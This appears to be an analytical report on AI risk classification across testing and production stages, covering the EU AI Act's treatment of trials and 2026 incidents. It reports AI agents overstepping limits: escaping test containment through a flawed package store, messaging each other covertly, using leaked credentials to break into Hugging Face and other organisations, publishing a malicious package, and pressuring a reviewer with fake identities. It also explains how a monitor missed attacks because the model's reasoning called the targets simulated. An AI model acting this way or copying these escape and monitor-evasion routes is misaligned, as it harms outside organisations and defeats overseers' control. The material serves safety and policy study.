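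In August 2026, preliminary evidence suggested that Astra, an unreleased OpenAI model, might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the safeguards the company adopted in response. OpenAI already required monitoring for training and evaluation runs in which models of a certain strength used tools. From 7 August, it required monitoring whenever Astra used tools for any purpose. It also applied its strictest isolation rules to all work with Astra and kept many jobs paused until they met the new standard. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical level, the company's first such designation. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

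Astra had no outside users at that point, so a risk class based on exposure would have been low. But low exposure during testing depends on containment, and a model that is good at finding security flaws may be able to break out. An assessor therefore cannot treat the test environment as proof that such a model's exposure is low.

Classifying a system by capability also has a weakness, because the class can be assigned only once the system has been evaluated. Astra had its abilities before 7 August, while OpenAI's rules for it were looser. Until that summer, OpenAI's monitoring had concentrated on internal deployments and large training runs and did not cover every run in which models used tools. OpenAI tightened the rules on a suspicion and confirmed the level 25 days later. This was the right order, since waiting for certainty would have left the model under weaker rules for longer.

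### The case for a lower class in testing

The most obvious reason to put a system in a lower risk class during testing is that testing exposes fewer people to its errors. If a class should reflect risk, a system being tested on old records should not be in the same class as one running in production for a year. Classes that ignore this difference are also less useful to a regulator deciding where to send its inspectors.

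Another reason is that frameworks usually require evidence for a high risk class, and much of it can only come from testing. If the hospital had to prove that nurses catch the tool's errors before any nurse could see a ranking, it could never start testing. Canada's exemption for research is based on a milder version of this concern.

Strict rules also cost money and take time. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, and it accepted large costs and delays to secure its research environments. A company of that size can bear such costs and delays for a model like Astra. A three-person data team at a hospital might drop a project if a replay of old records needed outside reviewers and approval from the organisation's leaders. If the tool would have saved more patients than it harmed, dropping it would also do harm.

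These arguments are good reasons for lighter duties in testing, but they support a lower risk class only if every duty has to start as soon as the class applies. The exposure argument also depends on proof that the test is closed. A risk class based on the stage's name would have been wrong for the coding agent that deleted a live database while working in a staging environment.

### The case for a fixed class

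A pilot can grow to production scale without anyone deciding to launch it. Suppose the hospital tool ranks 1,000 patients in its first quarter and the number doubles every quarter as more departments ask for access. After seven doublings, or 21 months, it ranks 128,000 patients a quarter, more than the 100,000 in the production example. Because no single quarter looks like a release, a risk class that changes only when someone declares the system to be in production may never change.

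Canada's requirements apply from the first real client, so no one has to decide when a growing pilot has become a full deployment. The Government of Canada also treats a change in the affected population, or the use of the system for another service, as a significant modification that requires a new assessment. The drawback is that a pilot with 200 patients and a senior nurse checking every ranking has to meet the same requirements as a system in daily use across the country.

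Developers can also exploit labels. If "pilot" means fewer duties, a company has a reason to keep calling its product a pilot, much as some technology companies have left "beta" on finished products for years. A regulator can instead define stages by facts, such as the number of people affected, the end date and who checks the output. This helps, and CSET's results suggest that concrete descriptions also produce more agreement. But someone still has to verify the facts, and the developer usually has the information needed to do so.

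A third reason to keep the class fixed is that the worst credible harm to a patient is death in both the trial and production, and a patient in the trial has the same claim to protection as the 100,000th customer. Critics of fixed classes can reply that severity is only half of risk. This objection holds for duties that depend on scale, such as how many staff review error reports. It is less convincing for duties owed to each person. Telling patients about the trial and making sure someone can overrule the tool, for example, should begin with the first patient.

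A fixed class also lets developers learn early what evidence they will need. If the hospital finds out only at the end of its pilot that the tool is high-risk, it may not have recorded how often nurses corrected the rankings, and may have to run the pilot again.

### A fixed class with duties that vary

The two sides disagree less when a framework separates a system's risk class from the duties that apply to it. The framework can fix the class according to the system's purpose and increase the duties as exposure grows. One possible division for the hospital tool is as follows.

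| Stage | Class | Duties that start here |
|---|---|---|
| Offline test and test environment | High | State the purpose and the worst credible harm, protect the records, plan the later evidence |
| Silent run | High | Compare rankings with outcomes for different groups of patients |
| Supervised trial | High | Inform patients, check every ranking, set a maximum number of patients and an end date |
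| Internal use and limited release | High | Measure how many errors nurses catch, approve each new hospital separately |
| Production | High | Collect error reports from all buyers, keep someone on call who can withdraw a version |

The early duties are cheap and need no outside approval, which answers most of the objections about learning and cost. The limits on the trial keep it from growing unnoticed. At the pilot's rate of 1 in 10,000, a trial that stops at 200 patients would be expected to harm 0.02 patients. If the same trial drifted into routine use for 50,000 patients a year, at a rate of 1 in 4,000, it would be expected to harm 12.5 patients a year.

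Existing schemes already come close to changing a system's risk class with its stage. Canadian departments assess a system's level at the start of design, and most requirements apply once it affects real clients. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) arranges the company's safeguards by stage: containment in sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal deployment, and protection against misuse at scale after release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* would require structured safety documentation even earlier, before any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training through rewards) continues. OpenAI has said that it will revise its Preparedness Framework to bring the safeguards for training and deployment together.

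Separating class from duties does not stop gaming, because developers then have a reason to claim an earlier stage instead of a lower class. A default rule would limit the damage. If the hospital cannot show that its trial is still within the agreed number of patients and end date, the duties for the next stage would apply. A "high-risk" label may also deter hospital managers, insurers or investors, even when the duties amount to only a few pages of documentation.

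On balance, a fixed class with duties that vary by stage is the best of these options for a system with a known purpose. It keeps the early warning that a fixed class provides, without making a test on old records as burdensome as a national launch. A general-purpose model also needs a capability class, because it has no single purpose to classify and may be dangerous before it has any users.

Both classes can apply to one product. If the hospital rebuilt its tool on a frontier model such as Astra, the tool would still be high-risk because of its purpose, and the model would keep its Critical level for cybersecurity. The hospital could test how well the tool ranks patients, but it would have to rely on the developer to assess whether the model can break into other systems, because it could not realistically test that itself.

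## How the EU AI Act treats one system in the laboratory, in trials and on the market

The EU AI Act comes close to the approach that suits the hospital tool, in which the risk class stays fixed while the duties vary by stage. It classifies the tool by its purpose and ties most duties to its release. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026, giving developers more time to meet the high-risk rules and more ways to run trials.

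If the hospital is in the EU, its tool is high-risk, because Annex III of the Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use. Once the hospital sells the tool, the tool is probably also a medical device, and a device that needs an outside assessment is high-risk under a separate rule for products, Article 6(1). Most duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops a system and releases it under its own name. An organisation that uses the system is a deployer, so the hospital is both provider and deployer when it uses the tool in its own emergency department.

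| Stage | Status under the Act | What the hospital must do under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Offline test and test environment | Outside the Act | Nothing yet |
| Silent run | Probably outside the Act | Probably nothing yet |
| Supervised trial | Real-world test | Follow an agreed or approved plan, with safeguards for patients |
| Internal use | In service | Meet the full high-risk requirements, once they apply |
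| Limited release and production | On the market | The same, while each buyer takes on a deployer's duties |

The full duties therefore start with internal use, before the tool has a single customer.

### The exclusion for research and its limits

Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to research, testing or development of an AI system or model before it is placed on the market or put into service. The hospital therefore has no duties under the Act when it tests the system on old records, although data protection law still limits how it may use them.

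"Placing on the market" is the first supply of a system or general-purpose model in the EU as part of a commercial activity, whether or not the customer pays. "Putting into service" means supplying a system to a deployer for its first use, or the developer's own first use, for the system's intended purpose. A release therefore does not count as research just because it is free. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that researchers who publish code and models alongside a paper, on platforms such as GitHub, may fall under the Act. The Act might therefore apply to the hospital's data team if it posted the tool online after the offline test, though the team could argue that a free academic upload is not a commercial activity.

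Article 2(8) does not exclude testing in real-world conditions from the Act. Article 3(57) defines such testing as a temporary test of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. The test does not count as a release if it meets all the conditions of Article 57, for regulatory sandboxes, or Article 60, for tests outside them. If a trial stops meeting these conditions, for example by running past its time limit, an authority could treat the system as already in service.

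The Act's text does not settle whether the silent run is a real-world test, but the stronger argument seems to be that it is not. Although the run uses live data from a working emergency department, the tool's purpose is to help nurses set priorities, and no nurse sees its rankings during the run. The conditions for real-world tests include a way to disregard the system's predictions, which is pointless if nobody acts on them. They would also require consent from every arriving patient for a ranking that can't affect their care. A cautious hospital would ask the authority before starting the run.

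### Regulatory sandboxes

Article 57 requires every EU member state to have at least one AI regulatory sandbox, which it may share with other states. To take part, the hospital would agree with the national authority on a plan to develop and test the tool for a limited time before release. This sandbox plan can include a trial with real patients, and since the 2026 amendments it must then contain the trial plan too. The authority explains what the Act requires, helps the hospital identify risks and supervises the work. If the hospital cannot mitigate a significant risk, the authority can suspend the trial or end the hospital's participation.

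Under Article 59, a developer in the sandbox may also reuse personal data collected for another purpose, if the project serves an important public interest, such as better diagnosis or treatment, and anonymised data would not be enough. The developer has to keep the data in an isolated environment, so the legal sandbox here requires a technical one. Processing the data must not lead to decisions about the people in it. The hospital could therefore use this rule to develop the tool on old records, but not to rank new arrivals in a trial.

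At the end, the authority writes an exit report on the activities, their results and the lessons from them. The hospital can also ask for written proof of the activities it completed successfully.

Authorities cannot fine a participant for breaching the Act as long as it keeps to the plan and follows their guidance in good faith. If another authority, such as the data protection regulator, took an active part in the supervision and gave guidance on the law it enforces, the participant is also protected from fines under that law. The protection does not cover damages, so if a wrong ranking delays treatment for a patient with internal bleeding, the family can still sue under the ordinary liability rules. This division is sensible because the hospital can report a problem to the authority without risking a fine, and injured patients do not have to bear the losses from the experiment themselves.

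The European Parliament and Council also allowed the AI Office, the European Commission's unit for enforcing parts of the Act, to open an EU-level sandbox. This sandbox would mainly serve companies that build a product on their own general-purpose model, as well as very large online platforms and search engines. A medical device built on such a model would still need a national sandbox.

### Whether these sandboxes test systems or give advice

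Two legal papers published before the EU adopted the Act describe regulatory sandboxes differently. Sofia Ranchordás's *Experimental Regulations for AI* (2021) notes that sandboxes can waive rules, guide companies towards compliance or adapt enforcement. *A Sandbox Approach to Regulating High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2022), by Jon Truby and colleagues, puts more weight on testing. It proposes a safe space where companies try out products under safeguards, alongside strict liability for the harm they cause.

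The final text supports both views. Article 57 expressly covers testing and validation, and it allows trials in real conditions. But it does not require the authority to run any tests, and it sets no minimum accuracy or number of cases. A project could therefore be six months of meetings about documentation, or a trial that stops if the tool misses more than a set number of emergencies, and either would end with an exit report. The article also waives less than Utah did for Doctronic, because most of the high-risk duties start only at release. Its main concession is protection from fines.

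So participation alone proves little about how well a system works. A provider may use the exit report in its conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements before release. Regulators and outside assessors must take the report "positively into account" and may speed up their work because of it. Following an official European standard can create a legal presumption that the system complies, but the exit report does not. A hospital considering the triage tool should ask what the plan required the tool to show, on how many patients, and who measured the results. The hospital may not find out, because the exit report is published only if both the provider and the authority agree.

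The advice is still useful. A three-person data team may not know that the Act requires the tool to keep logs or that a nurse must be able to overrule it, and both are cheaper to build in early. The authority also learns how its rules apply in a working hospital. But a sandbox that mainly gives advice becomes a problem when a seller presents it as a test.

### Trials outside a sandbox

The hospital can also run its trial without joining a sandbox. Article 60 originally allowed this only for the uses listed in Annex III. The European Parliament and Council extended it to products covered by some other EU safety laws, including medical devices.

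*Article 60*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the hospital first to submit a plan to the market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products. The plan describes the trial's aims, methods, places, population, duration and monitoring. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the trial counts as approved, except in countries whose law does not recognise tacit approval, where the hospital has to wait for an answer. The hospital also has to register the trial in an EU database, but the public can see the entry only if the hospital consents.

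Tacit approval keeps a slow authority from blocking a trial, but it also lets a trial begin without any official having read the plan. The hospital would usually face another check, because Article 60 leaves in place any ethical review required by EU or national law and the separate rules on medical device trials. A company testing software that screens job applicants may face no comparable review.

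A trial may last only as long as necessary, up to six months. The hospital can extend it by up to six more months if it notifies the authority beforehand and explains why. Article 60 does not limit the number of participants, so a department that sees 50,000 patients a year could include about 25,000 in six months. At the pilot's invented rate of one harm per 10,000 patients, the expected number of harms would be 2.5. The authority should therefore insist that the plan set a maximum number of patients, but it can do so only if it answers in time.

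Patients must give informed consent before they take part. Article 61 requires the hospital to explain the purpose, conditions and expected duration of the trial, any inconvenience it may cause, and how to ask for a prediction to be reversed or disregarded. Patients may refuse, or leave at any time without giving a reason, and may ask the hospital to delete their personal data. The hospital must date and document the consent and give the patient or their legal representative a copy.

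Obtaining consent beforehand is difficult in an emergency department. In emergencies, EU medical device law can allow researchers to obtain consent after a study has begun, but Article 61 of the AI Act has no such exception. The hospital would have to leave out unconscious patients unless a legal representative could consent in time. Leaving them out protects them from an experiment, but it also removes from the results many of the sickest patients, whom the tool will have to rank in production.

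The last major condition is that people can effectively reverse and disregard the system's outputs. Since a nurse cannot undo a long wait, the hospital meets the condition more convincingly if the senior nurse checks each ranking before anyone acts on it. If a serious incident occurs anyway, the hospital must report it and act at once to reduce the risk, or suspend the trial until it has done so. It also remains liable for any damage.

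### Cars, aircraft and machines

Most of the Act does not apply directly to products in Section B of Annex I, such as cars and aircraft, because they have their own safety laws. The 2026 amendments moved machinery, which would include a typical warehouse robot, into this group.

The European Parliament and Council added Article 60a for real-world tests of these products. Member states can decide whether to allow the tests. If they do, they must first adopt a framework and notify the Commission of it, and each developer must agree on a plan with the competent authority.

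| | Sandbox (Article 57) | Trial outside a sandbox (Article 60) | Section B products (Article 60a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who accepts the plan? | The authority and the developer agree it | The authority approves it, and silence can count as approval | The authority and the developer agree it |
| How long can it last? | As long as the plan allows | Six months, plus up to six more | The same as under Article 60 |
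| What protects participants? | Safeguards in the plan | Consent, oversight and reversible outputs | Consent and oversight |
| Are fines for breaching the Act ruled out? | Yes, if the developer follows the plan and guidance | No | No |

Article 60a does not include the condition that outputs be reversible. This makes sense for a robotaxi, which cannot undo a turn into oncoming traffic, but it means the other safeguards have to work before the car acts.

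Consent also protects fewer of the people at risk. A passenger can agree to a test, but the company cannot ask every cyclist on the route. The Act requires consent from people who participate, and a cyclist passing a test car presumably isn't participating. Cyclists and pedestrians have to rely on the plan, the person overseeing the test and ordinary vehicle law for protection.

### Duties at release and the new dates

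Before releasing a high-risk AI system, a provider needs a quality management system, a process for managing risks, suitable data, technical documentation, automatic logs and instructions for users. The AI system must allow human oversight and be accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose.

A conformity assessment then checks these points. If the hospital tool were high-risk only because Annex III lists triage, the hospital could do the assessment itself. If the tool were a medical device, the hospital would follow the procedure in the device rules, which usually involves an independent assessor for this kind of software. After release, the provider must monitor the tool and report serious incidents.

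Each buyer must follow the tool's instructions, assign trained staff to oversee it and keep the logs it controls. Before using the tool, a public hospital must also assess how that use could affect people's fundamental rights.

These duties take effect at release, but the evidence that providers have met them has to come from earlier stages. The Act requires providers to test high-risk systems before release against measures and thresholds they have set in advance.

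The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and applying the rules on the original schedule would have made compliance more expensive.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models begin |
| 2 August 2026 | The Act's general start date, when the Commission can begin enforcing the duties on general-purpose models |
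| 2 August 2027 | National sandboxes must be running, a year later than first planned |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules begin for Annex III uses, 16 months later than first planned |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules begin for products under Article 6(1), a year later than first planned |
| 2 August 2030 | Providers and deployers of older high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply |

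A commercial version of the hospital tool could fall under both the 2027 date, as triage software, and the 2028 date, as a medical device. The amendments require it to follow the assessment procedure in the device rules but do not expressly specify which date applies. The hospital should plan for the earlier date, December 2027.

The delay also gives providers an incentive to release systems early. A provider that lawfully releases even one unit before the relevant date can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new high-risk rules, as long as it does not significantly change the design. The hospital could therefore benefit from rushing out a first sale in November 2027, and might later hesitate to make a large improvement because that would end the exemption. For a tool meant for public hospitals, the exemption would probably end in 2030 anyway, and medical device law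 applies throughout. Annex III systems without a product law of their own, such as software that ranks job applicants, have fewer such limits.

### The 2026 incidents as a hard case

The research exclusion is based on the assumption that testing before release does not affect the public. In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. One target was Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

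The OpenAI incident involved models at different stages. The Next Web reported that one of them was Sol, the company's flagship. But Andrš (2026) notes in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that, according to OpenAI's technical report, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. Article 2(8) may therefore cover one model in the incident but not another.

The relevant duties are those on general-purpose models. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties began in 2025, but the Commission gained the power to investigate, order corrections and impose fines only in August 2026, as Tech Policy Press explains.

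### Arguments about the Commission's reach

The case against the Commission starts with the Act's definitions. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, notes that the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. A company becomes the provider of a model by placing it on the market. On this reading, OpenAI's research model had no legal provider, so nobody had duties for it. Article 2(8) leads to the same result for the test itself.

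The exception for real-world tests does not easily fill the gap, because it covers deliberate trials of a system for its intended purpose, and OpenAI meant to keep its models inside the test environment. The result is awkward, since a hospital that wants to show rankings for 200 consenting patients needs a plan and approval, but a laboratory whose agent reached the internet by accident needed neither under these rules.

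The Commission has a stronger argument for models that are already public. Article 2(8) exempts testing before release, so it does not naturally cover further tests of a released model. A company could respond that it tested a different version, and Huxiu notes that the OpenAI models were running with reduced safeguards. This response is weak if the company only switched off filters around the model, because the model itself stayed the same, but stronger if the company had retrained the model to refuse fewer requests.

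Another argument is that the duty to assess systemic risk applies before release, because Article 55 covers risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its release and use. A company with a model on the market could therefore breach the Act by failing to assess the dangers of its own tests. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The companies could answer that "development" in Article 55 means only the development of models they go on to release.

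Andrš argues that even models a company never releases to the public may fall under the Act. That depends partly on whether internal use counts as a release. If it does, the Act would treat a prototype that engineers use every day differently from one that exists only for an experiment.

A ruling for the companies would also affect which incidents regulators hear about. Bastians and Herbosch's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) concludes that OpenAI's incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. OpenAI did inform the AI Office. The most obvious gap would be an escape involving only unreleased prototypes, which could do as much damage as an escape by a public model. As act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* points out, the Commission has made clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, so companies have one less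 reason to stay silent in doubtful cases.

Timing is also a difficulty, because OpenAI disclosed its incident in July, before the Commission's powers began on 2 August. The duties already applied, but the company could object to a fine for something it did before anyone could impose one. The Commission could avoid much of this dispute by focusing on any failures that continued after 2 August.

The Commission's legal position is strong when it examines how companies assess the risks of their released models, including in tests. It is much weaker if the Commission has to show that duties applied to a prototype from the start. Lawmakers could remove the doubt by tying some duties to a model's capability or to the tests a company runs. Illinois has moved in this direction. Its AI safety law lists development among the activities it regulates, Huxiu reports, although the main disclosure duties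 in US state laws still begin at deployment.

### The state of the inquiries

The first requests for information, which Huxiu dates to August 2026, went to more than 30 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said they covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

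Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) made the Commission's interest in the two incidents public on 14 October. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests. Stanciuc reports that the Office also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisations in the EU. The answer could matter legally because the Act defines systemic risk partly by its impact on the EU market.

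As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against either company. A spokesperson said it was still assessing their replies. Bloomberg's sources expected investigations to begin in December or January. A company that has broken the rules could be fined up to 3% of its annual sales.

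## Harm caused during testing

Lighter duties in testing make sense if little can go wrong there. People who see testing as the low-risk stage can argue that the system's actions are contained, that no outsider is exposed to harm from a failure, and that someone is watching who can stop the test.

All of this is true of the hospital tool's offline test, but an AI agent can run code and send messages. In 2026, several organisations discovered that their agents had attacked outsiders during tests. Anthropic concedes in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that such a test "may appear to be low-risk" when its targets are all fictional.

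The 2026 incidents happened mainly in tests of hacking ability. In a typical test, an agent must break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the flag. Developers use these tests before release to find out what a model could help an attacker do and which safeguards it needs. Each attempt by an agent is called a run.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | UK AI Security Institute |
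|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access the testers intended | None | None | Open |
| How the agents got online | They exploited a flaw in a shared service | A setup error had left the connection open | They used the access they had |
| Scale | About 700 agents joined the attack | 6 of 141,006 runs in the first review | 10 of 122 runs |
| Time until the testers noticed | Six days after the attack ended | Up to three months for the first three incidents | About three days |
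| Effect on outsiders | Agents broke into part of Hugging Face | Models broke into three organisations | The institute found no resulting harm |

### Containment at OpenAI

OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. The agents had no direct internet access, but OpenAI let them fetch the software packages they needed from an internal store that many research jobs shared. On 8 July, according to OpenAI's technical report, agents began using a previously unknown flaw in the store to reach the internet. They found login credentials that other people had accidentally published and used some of them to break into Hugging Face, where they ran code on 41 production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

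The boundary had failed before. In May, agents began leaving notes for one another in the store, and by 26 May some had used the store to get online. In late June, agents gained administrator rights over it. OpenAI took the store offline on 5 July, fixed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Agents were online again shortly after midnight on 8 July.

The repair closed a known route, but it gave little evidence of what else these models could find. Assessors therefore have to judge containment for a particular boundary and model, and judge it again when either changes. They also have to include every service the agents can reach, because a flaw in any of those services can give the agents a way out.

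The runs were also not separate, although OpenAI had intended them to be. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the store as a message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them later joined the attack.

A risk estimate that treats test runs as independent is unreliable if agents can share what they find. Suppose each run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out. Among 1,200 isolated runs, an assessor would expect one or two escapes. There is a 70% chance that at least one agent finds a way out, and if the agents can communicate, all 1,200 may then be able to use it.

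The agents had little to gain from the attack, even for cheating. They had already worked out how to generate the correct flags, but they expected the automatic scorer to check how the flags were obtained. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had not built that check, so the flags would have passed. They think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI says the agents were searching for solutions. On either account, the agents did real damage for the sake of a test score. An assessor can't dismiss a harmful action just because the system has no use for the result.

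### Exposure at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of them, a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. The models were told in their instructions that they were offline, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment, had left the internet connection open, so they did not have to escape the environment.

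In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target. It reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour, including one at a security company that the model had not targeted. In the remaining run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application before it concluded that the company was real and stopped.

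The testing nominally exposed no one, but it actually exposed anyone with a weakness the models could find online. Patients in the hospital's supervised trial would know about the trial, and a senior nurse would check their rankings. The three organisations had neither protection, and the two that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusion.

Six in 141,006 runs is about one in 23,500. This rate is an average over a large mix of tests, so it does not measure the risk of leaving a connection open. A model could be much more likely to attack an outsider when it has a connection and cannot reach its intended target.

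In August, Anthropic found records that its first search had missed, including those of a fourth incident, which occurred in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. That brought the total to seven runs, all in environments from the same supplier. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no further case of similar severity. The January incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months, so the absence of reported incidents is weak evidence of safe testing if a developer has not searched its logs.

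Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because the models had mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. It later reran Mythos 5 from points in the original record and edited the evidence given to the model. Clearer signs that the systems were real made little difference to the model's actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's decision to stop may have been chance, since it carried on in most of its reruns. Opus 4.7 responded more to permission, attacking much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

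The setup error put outsiders at risk, and the models' reckless behaviour then harmed them. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. Better behaviour by the models might have prevented some of them, but testers cannot rely on a model to behave well while they are still testing how it behaves.

### Monitoring at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its agents internet access to measure what a capable attacker could do with the agents. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the scope of the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the Mythos 5 actions came from nine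 of its 43 runs, or about one in five.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the reviewer, who refused. AISI's test environment protected the institute, in that no agent attacked the institute's systems, but it did not protect people outside.

Because the models had open internet access, the safety of outsiders depended heavily on someone noticing trouble in time. AISI had no monitoring built for this exercise, but its general security monitoring picked up an unusual data transfer on 28 July, three days after the unsanctioned activity began. Staff then stopped every run within an hour. AISI had accepted the risk of open access when it tested earlier, weaker models, and it admits that it did not revisit that decision quickly enough.

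In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, separates the causes in much the same way. He groups a similar case at Meta with Anthropic's because a testing error had also put Meta's model online. Martin sees a lack of monitoring as the common failure, which fits AISI's case and largely fits Anthropic's. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company watched some high-risk tests live but generally reviewed only a sample of records afterwards.

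It fits OpenAI less well. A monitoring tool there raised an alert on 27 June, nearly two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Staff traced it to agents that were using the package store as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that stopping the test was unnecessary. After the outage in July, staff shut down the store, but the leaders responsible for incident response still did not recognise how much the communication between agents mattered. More alerts would not have solved this, because the staff needed a rule for when to stop a test.

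Automated monitors can also miss harmful actions when they read the model's explanations for them. Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the record of Mythos 5's attack, and it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. The share rose to about 50% when Anthropic removed the model's written reasoning, which kept describing the targets as simulated.

### Why a test run can be riskier than a production run

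Tests of what a model can do differ from production in several ways. For example, testers switch off filters that block hacking requests, because the filters would make a dangerous model look harmless.

| | Capability test | Production |
|---|---|---|
| Filters against hacking | Off | Usually on |
| Instructions | Short and general | Include limits on harmful actions |
| Check before risky actions | Often none | A second model or the user, if switched on |
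| Tasks | Very hard, some impossible | Mostly ordinary work |
| Computing budget | Sometimes far above what customers get | Limited by the product |
| Model | May be a prototype | A released version |

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI measured how often a model compromises systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the standard instructions and tooling of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, could cut this rate to less than 1% of the baseline. A model that did this in 10% of runs with the simple test instructions would do so in fewer than one run in 1,000 with the production ones. OpenAI was assessing its own product and reported how large the reduction can be, which may not be typical, but even a tenth of that effect would be large.

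Anthropic replayed three of its incidents against the safeguards it gives customers. The hacking filters would have stopped all three near the start, partly because the instructions openly described a hacking exercise. When Anthropic scored only the models' actions, each filter still flagged more than 40% of the steps in every incident. A separate check in Anthropic's coding tool, which reviews actions before they happen, was less consistent. It would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's.

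Impossible tasks add to the danger. No model has solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. In AISI's tests, an error in some of the instructions also led agents to believe that they could not succeed within the rules. This does not fully explain the rule-breaking, since agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had everything they needed.

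A large computing budget gives an agent more time to look for other ways to complete its task. OpenAI found that agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to probe their surroundings and join the message board. Anthropic's incident runs each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Hacking tests also favour persistence and inventive workarounds. Testers repeat these tests thousands of times, so even rare behaviour is likely to appear.

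### The number of runs in production

The best reason to think that production remains the riskier stage overall is that it has many more runs than testing. Suppose one test run in 1,000 harms an outsider, and production safeguards reduce that to one in 100,000. A programme of 10,000 test runs would then cause 10 incidents. Production would match that after a million runs, which a popular coding agent could reach quickly.

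The example probably exaggerates the danger in production, because OpenAI measured its reduction on hacking tasks, which few customers request. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack an outlier that required impossible tasks, great persistence and messages from other agents. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." AISI saw no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

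But some of these conditions also occur in ordinary work. One of the earliest attempts on OpenAI's package store came from an agent that had to complete a spreadsheet during training and could not open the files linked in it, a common problem in office work. Anthropic later gave its models software and data tasks that they could not complete without probing or crossing the boundary of their test environment. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs and the newer Mythos 5.1 in none. The tasks were designed to tempt the models, so these rates do not measure how often this happens in daily use, but they show that the behaviour also occurs outside hacking exercises and can differ greatly between versions.

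The evidence supports the claim that, for capable agents, one run of a capability test can be more dangerous than one run in production. It does not settle which stage does more harm in total, because that depends on how many production runs there are and how often customers set tasks that an agent cannot finish. None of the three organisations has published both numbers. Even if testing does little harm in total, that would not excuse a badly run test, because the people it harms did not agree to take part.

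### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with a safety operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian. The operator had been looking at her phone.

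A road test has no boundary to keep other people out, so Herzberg's safety depended on the software and the operator. Uber had recently reduced the crew from two operators to one. It had also disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking for whenever Uber's software was driving. As in the hacking tests, the developer had removed a safeguard that a customer would have had.

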